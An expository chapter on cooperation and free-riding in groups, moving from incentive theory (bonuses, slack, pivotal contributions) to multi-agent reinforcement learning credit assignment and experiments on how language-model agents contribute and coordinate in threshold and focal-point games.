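A bad apple who lives off other people's cooperation therefore stays above the average if $X$ is greater than $(B-C)/2$. If helping takes 4 from the helper and gives the partner 10, the limit is 3. Members of a large group almost never help each other when $X$ is above the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when it is below, ordinary members can always cooperate with each other if they are patient enough and see every action.

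An outside employer can also get ordinary workers to work if it has enough money and reliably pays everyone who does. If the money has to come from many payers, any of whom might refuse, large groups fail again because each payer would rather leave the paying to others.

Fines, refusals and wages for individual work all require someone to know who contributed. Members who see only the result cannot use them, so a large group of such members has little protection against those who stop contributing. The shared pump is an exception if the water shuts off automatically for a household that stops paying, because the household then loses the benefit without anyone identifying it.

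### Paying identical people differently

An employer who sees only the result can still influence whether people trust each other to work. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004), the economist Eyal Winter looked for the cheapest bonuses that would make full effort the only equilibrium, so that nobody would hold back for fear that others might.

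Suppose a project succeeds only if two agents each complete a task. Working guarantees that an agent completes the task but reduces that agent's payoff by 1. An agent who shirks still completes it half the time. Each agent receives 2 if the project succeeds. When one agent works, working is a best reply for the other because it raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, an increase worth 1, which offsets the lost payoff. But when one agent shirks, working raises the chance only from 25% to 50%. This increase is worth 0.5, less than the payoff lost by working, so both agents shirking is also an equilibrium.

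A bonus of 4 would make it worth working even alone. Paying it to both agents would remove the bad equilibrium at a total cost of 8. But the employer can pay one agent 4 and the other 2. The agent with the larger bonus will work whatever happens, and the other, knowing this, will work too. The employer saves 2 by treating identical agents unequally. (Each bonus has to be very slightly higher to break ties.)

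Winter proved that the cheapest scheme gives every agent a different bonus if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional agent raises the chance of success by more than the previous one did. He also found that tiny differences between agents can justify large differences in pay.

With ten agents whose tasks succeed 90% of the time even if they shirk, the bonuses range from 10 to about 26 and total 168. Equal bonuses would have to total 258. As in the chain of households, the agent with the largest bonus will work alone, the next needs one colleague to work, and so on down to the agent with the smallest bonus, who needs all nine others. The scheme gets all ten agents to start, but if the best-paid agent stops, the rest stop in turn. Raising the other nine bonuses by a ninth would let each of those agents work with one fewer colleague. The total would rise by about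 9%, to 184, and the others would keep working if one agent stopped.

In slides for a talk, *Incentives and Discrimination* (2024), Winter notes that it is cheaper to have agents act one after another. In the two-agent case, if the second agent sees what the first does and works only if the first has worked, shirking by the first agent would reduce the chance of success from 100% to 25%. A bonus of 1.33 is then enough to make the first agent work, and the total paid in bonuses falls from 6 to 3.33. But the second agent has to see the first agent's effort as well as the result.

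### How much slack to keep

A group can also protect itself by having more contributors than it needs. Suppose a task needs ten contributors, and each member who means to contribute fails to do so 5% of the time. The table shows how much one or two spare members help.

| Members | Chance that the group succeeds | Chance that a member is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 63% |
| 11 | 90% | 32% |
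| 12 | 98% | 9% |

As before, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal is greater than the cost divided by the benefit. If the benefit is four times the cost, that chance must be above 25%. Members will then keep contributing in a group of eleven, but in a group of twelve each would rather stop if the others continue. The second spare member makes the group more reliable only if members keep contributing anyway.

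Slack also hides a member's departure from others who see only whether the group succeeds or fails. If a group of eleven permanently loses one member, its failure rate rises from one in ten to four in ten, but it may take several failures before anyone is sure that something has changed.

### Six agents and a shared target

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one language model in a group lets the others down. They used a game from a 2008 experiment with people. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions reach 120, they keep what they have left. If not, they all lose everything with probability $p$. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

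The agents saw every player's contribution after each round, so this was not result-only feedback. They could not send messages, and they had to work out the running total themselves because the prompt did not show it.

If the total is exactly 120, a player who contributed $x$ keeps $40-x$. Contributing nothing instead would make the group miss the target, and the player would keep 40 with probability $1-p$. The player therefore has no reason to stop if

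$$x \le 40p$$

Six such contributions can add up to 120 only if $p$ is at least one half. For any $p$ below 1, the only other equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. In equilibrium, the group never contributes more than it needs, because contributors would then give less. When the risk is below one half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind companies might use to run many agents at once. The Qwen and Grok versions did not use extended reasoning. The table shows results from self-play. Payoffs are averages over eleven levels of risk from zero to certainty, and the best possible average is 25.5.

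| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Same, told that only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, although this cost them money and helped nobody. All the models except Grok gave close to an equal share at every level of risk above zero. People in the 2008 experiment did respond to risk, reaching the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

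Extreme caution could explain contributions at low risk, because a very cautious player might prefer keeping 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of keeping 40. It can't explain contributions at zero risk. Moral language in the prompt wasn't the main cause either, because most of the models still contributed at zero risk after Huynh and colleagues replaced words such as "disaster" with neutral ones. Contributions fell sharply only when the prompt also told agents that only their own payoff mattered, and even then Grok's barely changed. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, a clearer distinction between low and high risk than any other model made.

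When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified correctly whether reaching the target or contributing nothing would pay more. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five scripted partners. The model found the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was an equal share. In some games the partners always gave 0, so the group could not succeed, and in others they always gave 4, so it could not fail. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost completely stopped contributing once it could make no difference. Qwen gave another 8 to 12 units on average, and Grok another 11 to 16. Nobody showed the models the total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this extra giving.

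### One unreliable partner

Qwen's groups nearly always failed because its agents usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing in the last. In mixed groups with 108 units before the last round, where everyone had to give 2 more to finish by equal shares, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini.

| Model | Six copies reached the target | Five copies and one Qwen agent |
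|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11 of 30 games |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9 of 30 games |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30 of 30 games |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 30 of 30 games |

Five Gemini agents who each give an equal share contribute 100 units. If Qwen gives 18, the total is 118, two short of the target. The other agents did not stop contributing in response, because they could not see the missing contribution until the game was over. Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen, 298 would have reached the target if every Qwen agent that gave nothing in the last round had given 2 and all other contributions had stayed the same.

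Claude's groups survived because they contributed slightly more than they needed to. In the games with one Qwen agent, the Claude agents gave about 21 units each, and the group's total averaged about 127. The next table gives the average payoff per Claude or Gemini agent, comparing what the Claude agents gave up through this surplus with what the Gemini agents lost without it.

| Risk of losing everything | Six Gemini | Five Gemini, one Qwen | Six Claude | Five Claude, one Qwen |
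|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 20.0 | 9.2 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

Claude's overpaying cost each agent about 1 unit when every partner was reliable. At 90% risk, it saved more than 9 units when one partner was unreliable. On these figures, overpaying is worthwhile if the chance of having one unreliable partner is above about 11% at 90% risk, or about 21% at 50% risk. At 10% risk it is almost never worthwhile, because missing the target does little harm. These break-even points are rough because only ten games at each risk level included a Qwen agent.

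Slack greatly reduced payoffs in Grok's groups. At 50% risk, six Grok agents averaged 5.9 units each, but they would have averaged 20 if they had all given nothing.

Generous partners also led others to give less. When grouped with five Grok agents, Claude gave an average of 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and Luna 10.5. Claude and Gemini mostly cut back after the group had reached its target, when giving less did no harm. Luna mostly cut back earlier, which used up the margin that Grok's contributions provided. With five Luna agents and one Grok agent, the group missed the target in 23% of games.

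### Which models would spread

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would become most common if agents tended to copy whoever earned more. The models did not actually copy each other. The result depended on whether the population was one group of six or a larger population that formed new groups at random.

Qwen earned more than the other members of its group at every level of risk tested. Everyone in a group faces the same outcome, so whoever contributes less earns more, unless they all lose everything. At 90% risk, a Qwen agent's habit of stopping early greatly reduced its own earnings and those of its five Gemini partners, but it still averaged 9.5 units to their 9.2. Copying Qwen therefore made groups worse, and at 90% risk they would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally common.

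In a population of 30, agents could also compare themselves with members of other groups. Gemini agents in groups without Qwen earned 20, about twice what Qwen earned by letting its partners down. At 50% and 90% risk, Gemini took over almost completely, and a population of seven or eight was enough for it to win. At 10% risk, Qwen still won because missing the target reduced earnings so little.

The advantage of stopping early in a single group also depended on how strongly agents responded to differences in earnings. When they responded weakly, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly beat Qwen at 50% and 90% risk. The winners also changed when Huynh and colleagues removed some models from the comparison, so the ranking applies to these five models in this game and is weak evidence of how others would fare.

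## Training agents on a shared reward

The Qwen agents that stopped contributing in the last round did so in game after game because the model did not change between games. Reinforcement learning changes a program by having it try actions, giving it a number called a reward, and making it more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. The simplest way to train a group is to run many attempts, called episodes, and give every agent the same reward, equal to the shared result.

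A common reward removes the incentive to free-ride. Each of the ten agents who split their output equally received a tenth of what it added but bore the whole burden of its own effort. If all ten learn from the group's total, each receives the full value of what it adds, and any penalty the designer includes lowers every agent's reward equally. The pricing programs that learned to fight price wars had no common reward, since each learned from its own profit.

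The agents still have to find out which of their actions helped. Working out how much one agent's action contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment.

### Finding one agent's effect in the total

Suppose n agents each contribute 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and the reward is the sum. Each agent's choice has a variance of 1/4 and the sum has a variance of n/4, so each agent accounts for 1/n of the variance in the reward. That is 50% with two agents and 1% with a hundred.

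An agent can estimate its own effect by comparing the average reward when it gave 1 with the average when it gave 0. The true difference is 1, but the other agents' choices blur it. After $T$ trials, the standard error of the comparison is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{T}}$$

The effect is twice the standard error when the number of trials, $T$, is $4(n-1)$ for $n$ agents. That is 4 trials with two agents, 396 with a hundred and 3,996 with a thousand. All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the group doesn't have to repeat them for each member.

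Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. They also found algorithms that use local rewards and need only a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents.

Learning can be far slower when the agents' contributions are combined in some way other than a sum. If success requires all ten agents to contribute, and each independently contributes half the time, an agent's choice changes the outcome in only one trial out of 512 on average. With twenty agents, it does so in one out of 524,288.

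The other agents are also learning, so their behaviour keeps changing. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that even if each agent experiments only occasionally, a group often has at least one agent experimenting. If each of ten agents experiments in 5% of rounds, at least one experiments in about 40% of them. An agent whose reward falls can't tell whether a partner was experimenting, a partner has permanently changed its behaviour, or the group was unlucky.

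### The climbing game

Learning can go wrong with only two agents. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a common-interest game they called the climbing game. Each agent has three actions, which we can call high, middle and safe, and both agents receive the same reward, shown in the table.

| | B chooses high | B chooses middle | B chooses safe |
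|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses high | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A chooses middle | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A chooses safe | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The highest reward the agents can earn is 11. But suppose each sees only its own action and its reward, and both begin by choosing at random. On average, A earns −6.3 from high, −7.7 from middle and 3.7 from safe, while B earns −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore gradually shift to safe, where they earn 5.

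While A stays at safe, B discovers that middle earns 6 and switches to it. A then discovers that middle earns 7 and follows. They stop there because an agent that tries high alone earns −30. Both would have to switch to high in the same round to earn 11. If each tries high in 1% of rounds, they do so together about once in 10,000 rounds, and nearly all of their other attempts at high end in a heavy loss.

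If the pair ever reached 11, it would probably stay there. High would be A's best action whenever B chose it more than about 65% of the time, assuming B split its other choices evenly between middle and safe. But the agents judge high while their partner is still choosing mostly at random. People playing minimum-effort games in large groups were cautious for a similar reason.

Claus and Boutilier proved that agents who learn this way eventually settle on a Nash equilibrium if they never stop trying each action but experiment less and less, and if they gradually give new rewards less weight. The outcomes worth 7 and 11 are both equilibria, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the better one. Settling may also take a very long time, because each switch along the way requires experiments, which become rarer.

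Letting the agents see each other's actions made little difference in a simple coordination game. They then knew what every pair of actions was worth, but they still chose by averaging over what their partner usually did. Claus and Boutilier found that optimism could help more. They tested it in a game where two pairs of actions earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and combining an action from one good pair with an action from the other loses 10. Agents who rated each action only by its best possible outcome did badly because they had no way to choose between the two good pairs. Agents who also considered their partner's habits ended up earning 10 every time.

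An agent that sees only its reward can also be optimistic, by rating each action by the highest reward it has ever produced. In the climbing game, A would rate high at 11, middle at 7 and safe at 6, and so choose high. But random rewards can mislead such an agent. If the middle pair gave 14 or 0 at random instead of always 7, the agent would rate middle at 14 and prefer it to high. A compromise is to ignore most low rewards early on, when partners are still guessing, and count them all later.

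### The result with and without one agent

A designer who can calculate what would have happened without an agent can give that agent a much clearer signal. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea, now known as the difference reward. If $G$ is the shared result, agent i receives

$$D_i = G(\text{everyone}) - G(\text{everyone except } i)$$

When $G$ is the sum of the agents' contributions, $D_i$ equals agent i's own contribution, with no noise from the other ninety-nine. It also keeps the agent's aim in line with the group's, because agent i cannot change the second term and so can raise $D_i$ only by raising $G$.

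Difference rewards give every agent the full value of what it adds. The groups in Holmstrom's theorem could not afford to pay their members this way, but a training reward is only a number in a program, so it needs no funding.

Difference rewards can discourage a group from keeping spare contributors. When a task needs ten contributors and has exactly ten, each receives full credit for the success, but adding an eleventh reduces everyone's credit to zero because the group would succeed without any one of them. Random failures during training restore some of the credit. In the earlier example where each member fails 5% of the time, removing one of eleven lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60%, so each receives 0.3 of full credit on average.

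The calculation requires someone to know or simulate what would have happened otherwise. This is rarely possible with people, but programs can often restart from an earlier point. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes doing this for teams of language models that work from a shared record. To measure a message's value, the method reruns the team from the point where an agent wrote it.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version with two language models solving mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. During training, the Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's help, and the Thinker's reward depends on the difference between the two results. If the Solver is right both times, the Thinker gets no credit,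 whereas a shared reward would give it full credit. The Solver's credit can't be calculated this way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, four small models from the Qwen and Llama families scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the new method than with a shared reward. That is only five to eleven more problems, and the new method also used more computation. Other results were mixed. On the AMC23 test, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 25% to 35%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, another model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%.

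There is a mathematical reason to expect mixed results. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the Solver's solo result from the shared reward doesn't change what the Thinker learns on average, as long as that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. But the subtraction makes the training signal less noisy only if the solo result predicts well enough how the pair would have done.

### Training together and acting apart

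Designers can also give the training process more information than the agents will have later. A common approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, adds a second program called a critic. The critic receives what every agent observed and did, and estimates how good each action was. If a hundred agents produced a total of 48, and the critic's data show that ninety-nine of them together contributed 47, it can immediately credit the remaining agent with 1. After training, each agent acts on its own observations without the critic.

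These agents exchange no messages when they act, but they do much of their coordinating beforehand, in training, as if Schelling's couple had agreed on a meeting place before entering the store. An agent trained in a different group may have learned a different convention, and would then have no such prior agreement with the others.

### Lazy agents

In 2017, the computer scientist Peter Sunehag and his colleagues described what they called the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do the work and another learns to do almost nothing. For example, a trained robot might collect 8 parcels an hour by itself. A beginner that moves at random collects 1, but gets in the way, so the trained robot collects only 5. The shared reward is 8 if the beginner stands still and 6 if it moves, so the beginner learns to stand still, although two trained robots could collect 14 between them.

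The beginner's first clumsy attempts lower everyone's reward, and it gives up before it has learned enough to be useful. This isn't free riding, since the beginner would also be better off at 14. As a remedy, Sunehag and his colleagues proposed value decomposition, which learns a separate value for each agent's action so that the values add up to the team's expected reward.

The problem has reappeared in language models that train together. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists it among five recurring ways such training goes wrong. The most detailed evidence comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied pairs of agents that solved mathematics problems by taking turns. Both agents were the same Qwen2.5 model with different instructions. One planned and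 checked progress, and the other did the calculations. They could read each other's messages, and every turn received the same credit, based on the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. During training, the calculating agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The agent often left its replies blank or repeated what the planner had written.

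Zhang and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the training algorithm, which divided the credit for each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn gets half the credit in the first and a quarter in the second. Conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so training reinforced them more strongly. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem, so they also gave credit for influential messages and trained the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help.

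The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of the model.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents before training | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents trained on a shared reward | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One agent trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents trained with all three changes | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Training on a shared reward improved the pairs slightly, but they still did worse than a single agent. This shortfall is better evidence that something is wrong than the fall from 75.0% to 74.4% on MATH500 that Zhang and colleagues emphasise, which is a difference of three questions out of 500. Influence is also an imperfect measure of contribution, because a message can change the next one for the worse. The agents could talk throughout, so a lack of communication can't have caused their laziness.

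In large groups playing Group Binary Search, people who kept their numbers the same often helped the group, so inactivity is not always a failure. A designer needs to know whether the group would do better if the idle agent worked, which difference rewards are meant to estimate.

### Learning from one's own payoff alone

Difference rewards and critics both use information that agents don't have if they see only the result. In theory, agents can reach a good outcome even if each knows only its own actions and payoffs, as in the black-box version of the public goods game. The economist H. Peyton Young published a rule for doing this in 2009, and he and the engineers Jason Marden and Lucy Pao published another in 2014.

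Under the 2014 rule, each agent is either content or discontent.

1. A content agent repeats its usual action, apart from very rare experiments, and remembers the payoff that the action usually brings.
2. If it experiments, or if its payoff changes, it reconsiders. It then either becomes content with the action and payoff it has just had, or becomes discontent.
3. A discontent agent chooses at random in each round until a payoff makes it content.

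A higher payoff makes contentment more likely. The agent becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{\,1-u}$, where $u$ is the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

Marden, Young and Pao proved that as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time on whichever combination of actions gives the highest total payoff, even if that combination is not a Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, they would choose high. In the public goods game where four players each have 20 units, they would all give everything. If one experimented by giving nothing, the payoffs of the other three would fall, and they would probably become discontent and start choosing at random, so the free rider would soon lose what it had gained.

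This works as a punishment only if every agent follows the rule. If one player ignored it and never gave anything, the other three would learn to maximize their combined earnings. They would still give everything, because each unit in the pot returns a total of 1.2 to the three of them, and the free rider would keep earning more than they did. The rule is therefore better suited to a designer who controls every agent than to a group whose members choose for themselves.

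The proof also assumes that payoffs don't vary by chance, since any random change would make agents reconsider. And it assumes that the agents are interdependent, meaning that however they are currently acting, any part of the group can affect the payoff of somebody outside that part. Games in which contributions add up meet this condition, but threshold and minimum-effort games do not. For example, if nobody is contributing in a game that needs two contributors, one player who starts to contribute doesn't change anyone else's payoff. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover some of the games in which coordination is hardest.

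Convergence can also be extremely slow. Discontent agents find the best combination by chance, and ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, while twenty have about 3.5 billion. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes agents less likely to accept a bad choice, but it also makes a bad choice harder to correct. Suppose we rescale the payoffs of the climbing game so that −30 becomes 0, 11 becomes 1 and 7 becomes 0.90. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, an agent always accepts 11 but also accepts 7 about 64% of the time, so the pair will often settle for 7. When $\varepsilon$ is one in ten billion, an agent accepts 7 only about 11% of the time. But the rule for two agents limits experiments to a rate of $\varepsilon^2$, so a pair that did settle for 7 would in practice stay there forever.

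Young's 2009 rule has a weaker guarantee. It keeps agents at a Nash equilibrium most of the time if the game has one in which nobody randomises and the payoffs have no ties or similar coincidences. In the climbing game, agents could satisfy this guarantee by staying at the equilibrium that pays 7.

### Estimating what others gain

Many groups have no shared reward to learn from. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) gave each agent only its own reward, which brings back the incentive to free-ride. They then tried to make the agents care about each other.

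During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own rewards and uses these predictions to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. A social preference turns these estimates into an incentive. A benevolent agent benefits when others do well, while an agent that dislikes inequality loses when it is ahead of the others or behind them. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and sends no messages. The agents therefore learn from much more than a shared result.

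Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each method using three random seeds, which are starting points for the chance events in training. They then trained the chosen version from scratch with eight new seeds. In the game Clean Up, five agents earned a point for each apple they ate, but apples grew only if somebody cleaned the river, and cleaning earned no points.

| What agents learned from | Total apples | Apples eaten by the worst-off agent |
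|---|---|---|
| Own rewards only | 248 | 5 |
| Others' true rewards, benevolent | 1,530 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards, benevolent | 1,286 | 83 |
| Estimated rewards, averse to inequality | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents with estimated rewards still cleaned the river, and their division was fairer than that of agents with the true rewards. The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples, but some ate while others cleaned, and at least one got no apples.

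The method was less successful elsewhere. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents had to leave enough apples for the trees to recover, the best version using estimated rewards produced 416 apples, compared with 211 for agents that learned only from their own rewards and 744 for the best version using true rewards. When agents in Clean Up could see only part of the map, inequality-averse agents without memory produced nothing. They still estimated others' rewards accurately, but they failed because they also used a forecast of how well the others would do in future, which became misleading when agents saw different parts of the map.

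In the Escape Room test, five agents are in a room whose door opens if at least three of them pull a lever at the same moment. Each agent loses 1 for pulling the lever and gains 10 for being at the door when it opens. The highest possible total is therefore 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Agents that learned only from their own rewards almost never escaped. Inequality-averse agents using estimated rewards reached 17 with every seed, as did benevolent agents using true rewards.

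But success depended heavily on the exact design. Only 3 of 16 versions using estimated rewards reached at least 90% of the best total. In the successful groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, so they lost a point each time while the other two gained 10.

To get the agents to share the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a record of its estimates of how well everyone had done in past episodes, and reduced the reward of any agent that had been ahead. In the most successful version, the agents shared the lever under all eight random seeds. The worst-off agent gained about 1.3 per episode, but the total fell to 13.1.

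The fixed roles had been unfair, but they had also settled who should pull. Once every agent sometimes pulled, the group had ten possible sets of three and no way to choose one. Each agent pulled on the first move with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents do this independently, the chance that exactly three pull is

$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$$

In 18% of cases, exactly three agents pulled, as expected by chance. Agents choosing independently could reach at most about 35%, if each pulled with a probability of 0.6. An episode allows up to five moves, so a group that gets it wrong at first can try again, though often for a lower reward.

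Mohamed and colleagues then tested whether better information would help, using three seeds for each version. In one test, benevolent agents could see how far ahead or behind they were when they acted. In another, all the agents shared one accurate record instead of relying on separate estimates. The totals stayed at about 13.5. The agents could see from the accurate record who had pulled the lever most often, but not which three should pull it next.

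## How language-model agents depart from the theory's assumptions

Most of the calculations so far assume that agents choose independently, respond to fixed payoffs and cannot exchange messages. The agents in the Escape Room fitted the first assumption well, but groups of language-model agents can violate all three.

### Copies that choose alike

Suppose two delivery robots run copies of the same language model. They cannot talk, and each must go to the north or south door of a warehouse. Given this prompt, the model picks the north door 90% of the time because of a habit from training. The table gives the chance of success at two tasks.

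| Task | Two agents that toss coins | Two copies with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Meet at the same door | 50% | 82% |
| Cover both doors | 50% | 18% |

The copies agree because they share a habit, not because either influences the other. Their choices are correlated in the sense that someone who doesn't know the habit can learn about one copy's choice by watching the other.

If the model picks north with probability $p$, two copies with identical prompts go to different doors with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half, however capable the model is. Numbering the robots removes this limit, because the model can then send robot 1 north and robot 2 south. Using two models also helps if one picks north 90% of the time and the other picks south 90% of the time. They would cover both doors 82% of the time, but would meet at the same door only 18% of the time.

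In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of thirteen models on tasks where the two players had to choose the same action and tasks where they had to choose different ones. Each copy knew that the other player was running the same model, saw the payoffs and chose once. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 matching the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Several small models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above 0 when the players had to match but below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions.

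The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better than this when copies of the same model had to choose differently, and Luna scored at least 0.86. Identical players can't do better than random choice in such a game, so these models must have used something that distinguished the copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which would be enough to distinguish them, although the paper's discussion describes the copies as having no player index.

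Eleven smaller models also played in two teams of two or three. With two actions to choose from, the threshold game was the only one in which every model scored above 0. With three actions, nearly all scores in the other games fell below 0. The commercial models did not take part because of the expense, so it is unclear how they would do in larger groups. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make a group do worse when resources are scarce, which suggests that capability alone may not help when agents must spread out.

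Spare members can also help less when failures are correlated. In the earlier task that needed ten contributors, each of whom failed 5% of the time, two spare members raised the chance of success from 60% to 98%, assuming independent failures. If copies always fail together, for example because they all misread the same instruction, the group succeeds 95% of the time whether it has ten members or twelve. Ten copies therefore do better than ten independent agents, but adding more copies doesn't help.

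Copies may even have a reason not to free-ride. When ten agents split their output equally, each stops at a tenth of the efficient effort because it takes the other nine efforts as given. An agent that expects nine copies to choose whatever it chooses would compare only outcomes in which all ten efforts are equal. With an effort of $e$, its payoff is then

$$e-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

which is highest at the efficient effort of 1. This way of thinking is called superrationality. Philosophers dispute whether it is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the others'.

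Sinishaw and colleagues included the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if neither defects than if both do. Game theory predicts a score of 0. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they cooperated part of the time. But every copy knew its partner was the same model, and the scores don't establish whether this knowledge caused the cooperation.

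### What stands out to a model

People who match each other without talking usually do so because the same option stands out to all of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works for models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions, half from Amsterdam and half from Nottingham, from a 2010 experiment with people. The instructions were to pick any answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or choose the same answer as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

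The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. Schelling's respondents would score 1.5 on heads or tails.

In the main comparison, which covered seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the models agreed more than people did when told simply to pick. This is weak evidence of coordination skill, because nobody is trying to match under that instruction. It mostly shows that models vary less than people. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones.

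The models tended to choose whatever was central in a list or pattern, while people also drew on culture. When prompted for the answer most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human level in both sets, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer did not help. The model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the list, which is a poor focal point when partners see the list in different orders.

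A visible difference between players can help them divide things up. In another of Aharon and colleagues' tests, two players each decided who should get each of several disks on a board. If they agreed on a disk, the chosen player received its value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of that value. The disks' distances from each player suggest a way to divide them. Aharon and colleagues paired each of two GPT-oss models with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The smaller model earned an average of 28.5, and its human partners earned 18.8. The larger model also earned 28.5, but its partners earned 32.0 because the two sides claimed the same disk less often. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its own earnings to 27.3.

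Coordination is harder between models from different companies, since they may default to different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a small game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5. She can also switch a light on or leave it off for free, but she and Bob have not agreed what the light means.

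If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability $q$, using it is better than paying when

$$10q-10(1-q)>5$$

which holds when $q$ is above three quarters. With an unfamiliar partner, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally sensible, so $q$ is about one half and Alice should pay.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat. This worked with another copy of Gemini, but GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog and called that the natural convention. Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always paid. Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

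Hayler and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the prisoner's dilemma results by telling agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent convention should then have used the light successfully. Instead, GPT-5.2 paid about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and switched the light on for both animals. The models behaved as though they shared a convention with their copies when they did not.

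Even good focal points can conflict, as in Schelling's tax puzzle. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, agents could all choose the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or the lever marked with a big red arrow. Either rule works if every agent follows it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

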